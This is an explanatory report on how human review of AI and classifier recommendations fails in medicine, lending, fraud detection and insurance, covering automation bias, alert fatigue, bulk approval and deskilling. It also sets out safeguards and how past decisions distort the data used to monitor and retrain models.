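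### Do explanations make people accept wrong advice?

A display may also explain a recommendation, for example with a list of important features or a heat map that highlights parts of an image. An explanation can make a recommendation more persuasive whether or not it is right, although designers hope it will help people recognise bad ones.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested how explanations of an AI's answers affected online participants who judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions. The people and the AI were about equally accurate, so they had a good chance of correcting each other. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer even when it was wrong, so they were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

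Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 457 US hospital clinicians, who diagnosed the cause of breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased. One, for example, diagnosed pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps, which could show that a biased model relied on an irrelevant part of the image.

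Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with an explanation. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with an explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations didn't clearly make clinicians more likely to follow wrong advice, but they didn't protect against it either, even though the heat maps often showed the bias.

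Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people were more confident in a language model's answer when its explanation was longer, even though the answer was no more likely to be correct. People judged the answers more accurately when the explanation's wording reflected the model's confidence.

Explanations seem to help most when they make the answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked people to solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given explanations that were much easier to check than the maze was to solve. When checking took nearly as much work as solving, people tended not to check.

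This fits the earlier experiments, in which reasons helped loan evaluators who could spot contradictions among them, but lists of features did little for fraud analysts. A loan officer can compare a lender's explanation that "income fell by 40% in March" with the payslips, but can't do the same with a bar chart that gives "income" a weight of 0.31.

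## How human review fails and how it can be protected

Human review can fail in at least four ways. Reviewers may follow wrong advice, overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, dismiss a real alert after many false ones, or approve recommendations in bulk without examining them. These failures have different causes and show up differently in the records, so a safeguard against one may not prevent another. For example, making fraud analysts pause before each decision can't help them notice a fraud that the system never sent them for review.

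### Following wrong advice

When a doctor is unsure and the software is usually right, accepting its answer is often sensible, but the doctor cannot tell from an ambiguous image when the software is wrong.

In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

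| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm, because correct suggestions presumably raised the figures in the middle column. As Sánchez points out, an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than in systems used in clinics, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but it does not measure how often this happens in clinics.

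*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a newer study, tested nine readers who looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery wall) on brain scans with and without AI. Some scans had no aneurysm, but the AI marked one. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without AI and only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each group gave only 30 readings of these scans with AI and 30 without, so the study is weak evidence that long experience fully protects readers from the AI's errors.

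Wrong advice can also change how doctors manage a patient even when they classify the images correctly. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists in a simulation with misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A hospital that audited only the categories would record such cases as correct.

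Training doctors about AI may not prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received language-model advice that contained planted errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty with advice from any source.

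To count how often doctors abandon a correct answer for a wrong recommendation, a hospital needs to save the doctor's first answer, the system's recommendation and the final answer. If it saves only the final answer, it can't tell whether a doctor copied the system's mistake or made it independently.

### Missing what the system didn't flag

The absence of a flag is also a kind of advice. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which software misses a small tumour on a mammogram and flags nothing, and the radiologist, in the middle of a busy session, signs the image off as normal without looking closely.

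Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

People also miss more when there is rarely anything to find. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, lay volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) then tested professional radiologists by slipping 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms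 in one session, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

One cause is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Another is the base rate effect described earlier. A faint shadow might be ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. A woman with that shadow then has a 91% chance of having cancer in a test session where half the women have the disease, but only about a 6% chance in a screening programme where 6 in 1,000 do. A radiologist who treats the shadow as less alarming in the screening programme is reasoning correctly, but will miss more cancers.

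Software that sorts cases changes how common positives are in each group. Cancer is even rarer among mammograms the software labels normal, so a radiologist is likely to read them with less suspicion. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the concern that radiologists may unconsciously shift the point at which they call an image abnormal when a list has an unusually high share of cancers.

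A log of alerts doesn't show missed cases, because it contains only what the system flagged. Evidence of missed cases has to come from later events, such as a cancer diagnosed between screening rounds or a customer's fraud complaint, or from re-examining unflagged cases.

### Dismissing alerts after many false ones

Alert fatigue is the tendency to take alerts less seriously after seeing too many of them. A busy person may not have time to read them all, and also learns from experience that most are false, as with the sepsis alerts described earlier. In the first payments example, an analyst who dismissed an alert would be right eleven times out of twelve, and the mistakes would rarely be obvious straight away.

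Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to automatic reminders in patients' records. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same consultation. These reminders came from fixed rules, but there is little reason to expect people to be more patient with a classifier.

False alerts can annoy even people who like the system. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a survey of 124 endoscopists who used software that marks possible polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Nearly 78% liked using it, but half thought it gave too many false alerts. The survey doesn't show whether they ignored any real polyps because of the false alerts.

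If 92% of alerts are false, careful analysts should dismiss 92% of them, so a high dismissal rate doesn't prove alert fatigue. A more useful check is whether analysts were more likely to dismiss alerts that later proved real when it was late in a shift, on busy days or after a long run of false ones. Falling review times would be another warning sign, though they could also mean that analysts had become more efficient.

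### Approving in bulk

Sometimes the reviewer barely looks at the case. US health insurers process billions of claims a year, and a doctor's signature may be the last step before the insurer refuses to pay.

In 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of ProPublica investigated a system called PXDX at the insurer Cigna. The system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for it. Claims that didn't match went to Cigna's doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

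Cigna objected that its PXDX system speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and, since the review happens after treatment, denies no patient care. A patient whose claim is denied may still get the bill. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the practice to go ahead. PXDX used simple rules and didn't learn from data, but a classifier's recommendations could go through the same kind of queue.

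A heavy workload and a speed target are enough to make reviewers approve cases in bulk, even if they don't particularly trust the system. Bulk approval is also the easiest failure to detect if the firm records when reviewers open each file and make each decision. Appeals are much less informative. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal one type of refusal.

Some US states now require a clinician to make the decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. In California, a law in force since January 2025 allows only a physician or another competent health professional to do so. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is more specific about the review. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, it requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and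 not rely solely on a recommendation from elsewhere. Insurers can still use software to gather facts and suggest a decision.

Rejecting a batch of unopened files would clearly conflict with a duty of individual review, but a breach will be harder to prove if a director opens each file for 20 seconds and agrees with every recommendation. Knight argues that insurers should store the exact data, rules and recommendation behind each decision, because many can show only that someone clicked "approve". Her article comes from CureIS Healthcare, which sells software to insurers, but an investigator would need this information to judge whether the reviewer could have spotted a mistake.

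### Does working with AI erode skill?

Review can also get worse over time, because a doctor who relies on software for long enough may become less able, or less inclined, to find problems without it.

The evidence that attracted the most attention comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, excluding each clinic's first 100 procedures after the software was introduced. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

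Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The software may not be to blame. Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. The heavier workload may have left doctors more tired or rushed. He also doubts that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits.

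The patients may have been different too. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for whether patients were under or over 60, a crude correction because adenomas become much more common with age. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

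Detection fell most at the clinics that had started with the highest rates. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The results with the software switched on are also hard to explain by loss of skill alone. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Their skill would have had to fall so far that the software couldn't make up the difference. Changes in the patients or the workload seem at least as likely.

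Later studies have found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
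|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but there is no good evidence that the software taught them anything. As a group, they still found more afterwards than before, mainly because the doctors who had found the fewest polyps did few of the colonoscopies in the last phase. This lasting gain disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, but the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a fall of about 5 percentage points, which is close to the Polish result.

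The two studies also measured different things, because doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Norway no longer had the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it may be closer to a lapse of attention than a loss of ability, but either would affect patients examined on a day without AI.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports a study of 53 endoscopists over three years. In colonoscopies without AI, those who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. However, doctors normally learn a lot in three years, which could hide some harm from the software.

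Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established remedy for loss of skill. A hospital can watch for it by switching the software off for a random selection of sessions and tracking the results. Patients in those sessions might lose the software's benefit, so this is easier to justify where that benefit is small.

### Recording a judgement first

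The most obvious way to keep reviewers from following a classifier's wrong advice is to require them to record their own judgment before they see the advice. This also provides the record needed to detect when reviewers follow wrong advice.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Surprisingly, recording an answer first didn't lengthen the task, though this may not hold in a busy clinic.

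Having people record their own answer before they see the software's recommendation protects their independence more clearly than their accuracy. If the software is much better than the person, this practice could do harm by making the person less willing to change their answer. It makes most sense where the hospital wants two separate opinions, or where a wrong recommendation would be especially dangerous.

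### Forced pauses

A system can also make people wait before they see or accept a recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 online participants, who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to wait for the advice, some had to decide first, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong advice than ordinary explanations did. People disliked the most effective designs most, so professionals who have to use them all day may look for ways around them.

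Pauses quickly add up. A 30-second wait on each of 200 alerts would take up 100 minutes of an analyst's day.

Stronger interruptions can cause new errors. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to get either an alert or no alert when they ordered a blood thinner with an antibiotic that is dangerous to combine with it. The alert made the order very difficult to complete. Clinicians dropped the order 57% of the time with the alert and 14% without it. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs, a harm that a count of prevented orders would have missed.

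### Planted cases and random checks

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting cases with known answers in their normal work. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Evans and colleagues' experiment shows that a hospital can do it too. The effort is worthwhile because the radiologists missed far more cancers in their normal work than in a test they knew they were taking.

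To test whether reviewers follow wrong advice, some planted cases need a deliberately wrong recommendation. Somebody must make sure that these cases never affect a real patient or customer. The tests take up reviewers' time, and staff may see them as traps. If planted problems are too common or too obvious, reviewers will become more alert than usual, and the results will overstate how well they normally catch errors.

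Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases helps catch problems that the system misses. US laboratories have done something similar for decades with cervical smears, which staff check for abnormal cells under a microscope. Federal rules require laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the smears judged negative, including some from women at higher risk, before reporting the results.

Random samples of unflagged cases contain very few missed cases. If a random sample of 300 unflagged payments contains no fraud, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 missed frauds in every 100,000 unflagged payments. A bank can find more frauds for the same effort by sampling heavily among payments that scored just below the threshold, as long as it also samples some with very low scores, in case the model is giving such scores to a new scam.

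### Caseload limits and freedom to override

Nobody can examine a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so a limit on caseload is the most direct protection against bulk approval. The rules for cervical smears allow a person to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and they require the laboratory to reassess each person's individual limit every six months. Congress tightened the law in 1988 after reports that overworked staff were missing cancers.

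There is less evidence on where to set such a limit for other work. The Chinese loan officers described earlier made less profitable decisions at the busiest hours, but that study didn't test a cap. A cap is also expensive. Spending three minutes on each of the 300,000 Cigna claims would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 45 doctors working full time for the two months. An insurer that can't afford this could pay more of the low-cost claims automatically, which would be more honest than claiming to review them when nobody does.

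Having enough time to review a case is little help to reviewers who expect trouble if they disagree with the system. In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT reported that naviHealth, a company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. Managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction. A lawsuit brought on behalf of patients alleges that the company disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from the algorithm's predictions. UnitedHealth says the algorithm is only a guide and doesn't determine coverage.

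Reviewers can also face outside pressure to agree with an AI. Allan Tucker, another professor quoted by Science Media Centre, suggests that agreeing may feel safer than having to defend a decision to overrule it. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found support for this in an experiment with mock jurors, who were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it.

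No trial seems to have tested whether removing penalties for overrides leads to better decisions. The Chinese lender's officers made better use of their own information once the company began judging them on default rates, which suggests that incentives matter. But a firm shouldn't promise that overrides will have no consequences, however poor they are. It could ask for a short reason, though agreeing will always be less work if only overrides need one. It could also protect anyone whose override was reasonable given the facts at the time, and scrutinize people who accept wrong recommendations just as closely.

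### What an override rate can't show

The share of recommendations that staff override is, on its own, weak evidence that review works, though firms often cite it as proof. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 2% are wrong, and the reviewer overrides 2%. The 20 recommendations overridden may not be the 20 that were wrong.

| Which recommendations the reviewer overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors in the final decisions |
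|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong ones | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 wrong and 10 right | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 at random (average) | 0.4 | 19.6 | 39.2 |
| 20 right ones | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The review may have removed every error or doubled the number, and the override rate would be 2% in each case. In general, if e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overrides, and f is the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides, then

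override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

A firm that knows only the override rate can't work out d or f. Even if it also knows e, many combinations of d and f give the same override rate.

Changes in the override rate are just as ambiguous. A fall from 5% to 2% could mean that the model has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its advice. Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a safety indicator, together with tests of how well doctors perform without AI, but acknowledges that nobody has yet validated this.

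The firm can estimate d by using planted cases. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, d is about 70%. In the example, the reviewer would correct about 14 of the 20 real errors and introduce 6 new ones, which leaves 12 errors instead of 20. But with only 20 planted cases, the true value of d could be from about 46% to 88%. At 46%, the reviewer would correct about 9 errors and introduce 11, so the firm would do slightly better with no review.

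## How past decisions distort the data used for monitoring and retraining

Whoever plants a test case knows the right answer in advance, but with a real case, a hospital or firm has to wait for the outcome before it can check the classifier's score. By then somebody has usually acted on the score, and that action may have hidden or changed the outcome.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a lender refuses a loan applicant, it never learns whether he would have repaid. When a firm blocks a payment, the cardholder loses no money and may never report it, so the firm may never learn whether it was fraud. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions determine which past cases have a label, meaning a known outcome.

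In medicine the outcome is often visible but hard to interpret. If a patient stays well after a sepsis alert, the alert may have been false, or the treatment may have worked.

A lender that tests a new model only on borrowers it accepted can greatly underestimate defaults, because those borrowers are an unusually safe group. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues studied small loans made in Spain by the fintech company Monedo. Of the 39,579 applicants Monedo accepted in the normal way, 39% fell at least three months behind on payments. It had also approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of them fell that far behind. In a simulation, testing a model only on accepted borrowers put the default rate among those it approved at 1.4%, when the true rate was 21%.

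Human overrides make the problem harder. Suppose underwriters refuse applicants who have a court judgment against them, but the database doesn't record judgments. Among people with the same recorded income and debts, those who got loans are then safer than those who didn't, and the database has no record of the reason. Statisticians call the refused applicants' repayment outcomes "missing not at random".

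### Reject inference

Lenders have long tried to make up for the missing repayment data with reject inference, which means estimating whether refused applicants would have repaid and adding them to the training data. The crudest version counts them all as defaults. At Monedo's usual acceptance rate of 20% to 40%, the random sample implies that roughly 16% to 27% of refused applicants would have repaid. Counting every refused applicant as a default cut the model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.67.

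Another version uses a model trained on accepted applicants to label the refused ones, which assumes that the same patterns hold for both groups. A third, called parcelling, assumes that refused applicants default more often than accepted ones with similar scores, but someone has to choose how much more often.

Kozodoi and colleagues had the best results with a more selective method. It leaves out refused applicants who look very different from the accepted ones, because a model's predictions for them are unreliable. It also leaves out those who look almost the same, because they add little information. It then labels only the cases that a simple model predicts with high confidence. This raised the AUC from 0.798 to 0.817 and cut the default rate among the applicants the model would accept from 23.9% to 22.1%. In their simulations, an older method designed for data missing not at random did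 better once people overrode more than about a fifth of the decisions, but did very badly when overrides were rare.

Correcting the test mattered more than correcting the training. To estimate a new model's performance on all applicants, the lender randomly assigns each refused applicant an outcome, using the default probability from its current score, and then measures the model's performance. It repeats both steps many times and averages the results. This reduced the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that a lender using this test to choose its acceptance rate could earn up to 5.7 cents more per dollar lent, compared with up to 2.1 cents from their reject inference method. These estimates depend on assumed loan sizes and interest rates, and the data come from one lender.

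*AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small Malaysian businesses, trained on approved applicants. The model scored 264 refused applicants and rated none low risk. The paper presents this as evidence that the refusals reflected genuine risk, but nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so the result shows only that the model's ratings match the earlier refusals.

### Approving some cases at random

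Random approvals avoid most of these assumptions, but they cost money. The lender that earns 800 on a repaid loan and loses 6,000 on a default should expect to lose 56,000 if it approves 100 applicants with a true risk of 20%, and the default rate it observes could still be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. Approving 100 applicants with a risk of 14% would cost it only 15,200, but it would learn little about riskier people.

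The lender can save money by giving riskier applicants a smaller chance of approval and then weighting the results. An approved applicant who had a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 people. This works only if everyone the lender wants to learn about has some chance of approval.

Borrowers can be harmed too, since someone who defaults on a loan the lender expected to fail may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record. It also means that chance decides which of two identical applicants gets a loan. But a lender that never tests its refusals may go on refusing people who would have repaid. Small loans limit the harm to both lender and borrower, though someone who repays 200 might not have repaid 10,000.

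A payment firm can release a small random share of the payments it would have blocked to see which are fraudulent, as long as it refunds the victims. Asking the cardholder is cheaper and often answers the question without releasing the payment. But asking doesn't help if the cardholder never replies, or if a fraudster has talked them into making the payment.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

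Past decisions sometimes contain a useful natural experiment. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) developed a method called contraction for judges' pretrial release decisions. It relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

The same method could work for loan officers. Suppose officers A and B each get 1,000 applicants at random. A approves 900. B approves 700, of whom 49 default. The lender takes A's 900 borrowers, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 200 that the model rates riskiest. If 35 of the remaining 700 default, combining A's decisions with the model's ratings would have led to fewer defaults than B's decisions at the same approval rate. The comparison doesn't measure how many of the 100 people A refused would have defaulted, and it fails if A gets lower-risk applicants or offers easier terms.

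Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used differences between judges in a study of bail decisions in New York. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced failures to appear in court by up to about 25% without jailing more people.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that if decision-makers see facts that the algorithm doesn't, the data may support only a range of answers. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) also estimates upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure. Suppose a lender accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants and 40 default. The default rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. If the lender assumes that refused applicants are between one and five times as likely to default as accepted ones, the range narrows to between 5% and 9%. The narrower range depends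 heavily on that assumption, but the assumption is explicit, so the lender can examine and dispute it.

Agreement between experts is another possible source of labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose filling in missing outcomes for the kinds of cases that experts consistently judge the same way. Labels filled in this way would copy any prejudice the experts share. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested a related method in simulations based on calls to a child maltreatment hotline. Combining expert decisions with observed outcomes gave the best results except in one scenario, which the paper calls the method's failure mode.

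### When a successful treatment makes the risk look low

Suppose a model correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 30% risk of serious illness if untreated. The hospital treats anyone above 20%, and treatment halves the risk, so 15 of them fall ill instead of 30. An engineer notices that only 15% fell ill and recalibrates the model to match. Similar patients now get a score of 15%, which is below the threshold, so the hospital doesn't treat them.

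| Group of 100 patients | Score | Treated? | Patients who fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | Yes | 15 |
| Second, after recalibration | 15% | No | 30 |
| Third, after another recalibration | 30% | Yes | 15 |

The engineer has followed the data correctly each time, yet every second group goes untreated. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeated updating of this kind can make the score alternate forever between two values. The score can also settle on one value if small changes in it have only small effects on the outcome.

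A stable score can still lead to worse treatment, though. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher, the score might settle at 30%. The patient would then get a milder treatment that leaves the actual risk at 30%, so the score would be accurate, but the patient would be worse off than with full treatment.

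Predictions can also cause the outcome they predict. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital reserves it for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with failing lungs and a past stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of this, a retrained model puts the chance of survival for such patients at 0%, and the hospital won't find out if ECMO has improved in the meantime.

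A model can do this kind of harm while its AUC goes up. Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer. Half have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with treatment and 20% without. A model predicts shorter survival for the patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them to spare them the side effects. Their six-month survival falls from 40% to 20%. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because withdrawing treatment has widened the survival gap between the two groups.

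A similar example appears in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues. Conversely, the AUC may fall because the model is helping, as when doctors start giving high-risk patients an effective treatment that nobody received before. The paper also proves, in a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have changed anyone's outcome. If 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% still fall ill after doctors act on the score, acting on it hasn't helped them.

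### Estimating the risk without treatment

The doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to fall ill without the treatment. In the example, if a trial has shown that the treatment halves the risk, 15 illnesses among 100 treated patients imply an untreated risk of 30%, so the score should not change. But if the treatment really cuts the risk by only a third, the untreated risk is 22.5%.

Models that estimate a patient's risk with a given treatment, or with no treatment, do this calculation for many patients at once. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models ideally learn from randomised trials. If they learn from ordinary records instead, the hospital must know who got the treatment and must have recorded the facts that led doctors to give it. If doctors treat the patients who look worst, and nobody records how they look, the treatment will seem less effective than it is.

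A simpler approach is to keep a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom the hospital doesn't calculate a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk, and a score helps doctors decide who should take it. Women in the holdout set would get ordinary care without it, and engineers would use their outcomes to update the score. Patients who had a score but went untreated can't replace this group, because their doctors probably had reasons for not treating them.

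The ethical objection is that withholding the score from 100 patients in the earlier example could mean 15 more serious illnesses, if their doctors wouldn't otherwise have treated any of them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout set, the score will gradually become wrong for everybody. Under their assumptions, the total cost of the best holdout policy grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, so a population eight times as large has only four times the cost. This is a decent argument for a large national programme where the score brings a modest benefit, but a much weaker one for a single hospital with a treatment known to save lives.

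### Verdicts from people who saw the score

In money laundering detection, the only label available may be the analyst's verdict, and the analyst has usually seen the model's score. Suppose a model overrates the risk of student accounts that receive many small transfers. Of 100 such accounts, 10 belong to money mules, but analysts who see the high scores label 40 as mule accounts. The bank then records a positive predictive value of 40% instead of 10%, and the next model learns that 40% of such accounts belong to mules.

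*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that high agreement between staff and a model may mean that staff are relying on the model too much. High agreement therefore doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Systems that learn from every human answer, such as Zhang and colleagues' CARE, would pass on any errors that staff accept.

A bank can reduce the problem by having a second analyst judge a random sample of accounts without seeing the score. Where possible, it should also use evidence that doesn't depend on its analysts, such as convictions or complaints from victims. This evidence can also reveal some money mules that the model never flagged.

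### Labels that arrive late

Card fraud has better labels because customers report payments they didn't make, but they may take weeks to notice them. Frauds that analysts catch enter the records first, which makes a model look better than it is. Suppose there are 100 frauds in June. Analysts stop 60 of them at once, and customers report the other 40 over three months. If only 10 reports have arrived by the end of June, the system seems to have caught 60 of 70 frauds, or 86%, when it actually caught 60%.

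A model trained in early July would also learn from 30 fraudulent payments labelled as honest. If the firm waits until October, the labels will be nearly complete, but the fraudsters may have changed their methods. A sensible compromise is to train mainly on older payments, watch recent complaints for new scams, and compare each month's results after the same delay, such as 90 days.

Fraudsters' reactions and missing labels can also reinforce each other. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models this kind of loop, in which people respond to each new model and the decision-maker learns outcomes only for the cases it accepts. The paper calls training on the accepted cases alone a naive solution. For example, if a firm blocks large transfers to new accounts and leaves blocked payments out of its training data, the next model will be trained on hardly any fraud of that type.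 It may then start allowing those transfers when fraudsters have already switched to smaller ones.

### A monitoring plan

The first step is a silent trial, in which the model scores live cases but decision-makers don't see the scores. This tests the data feeds and shows how many alerts to expect. It also records outcomes that the scores haven't influenced, without taking away a score that people already rely on. Earlier lending or treatment policies will still have affected those outcomes.

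*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes such a trial, which Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran from January to June 2024. A model predicted how long each heart patient would stay, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them. Each month, the hospital compared the predictions with the actual stays, covering 1,052 admissions in total. That is about 175 a month, enough to notice a large fall in accuracy but too few to check small groups of patients separately.

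In another NHS evaluation, software ranked chest X-rays by urgency without showing radiologists the results. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the hospital used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents. But practice varies a lot. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that there is no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare, and little evidence on how organisations monitor or retire models afterwards.

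The hospital or firm should check a deployed model's calibration every month, at each site and for each important subgroup. *Validation is not enough* followed several clinical systems after deployment and found that calibration worsened earlier and by more than the ranking of patients did. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients. A monthly count of blank fields may therefore give an earlier warning than a monthly AUC.

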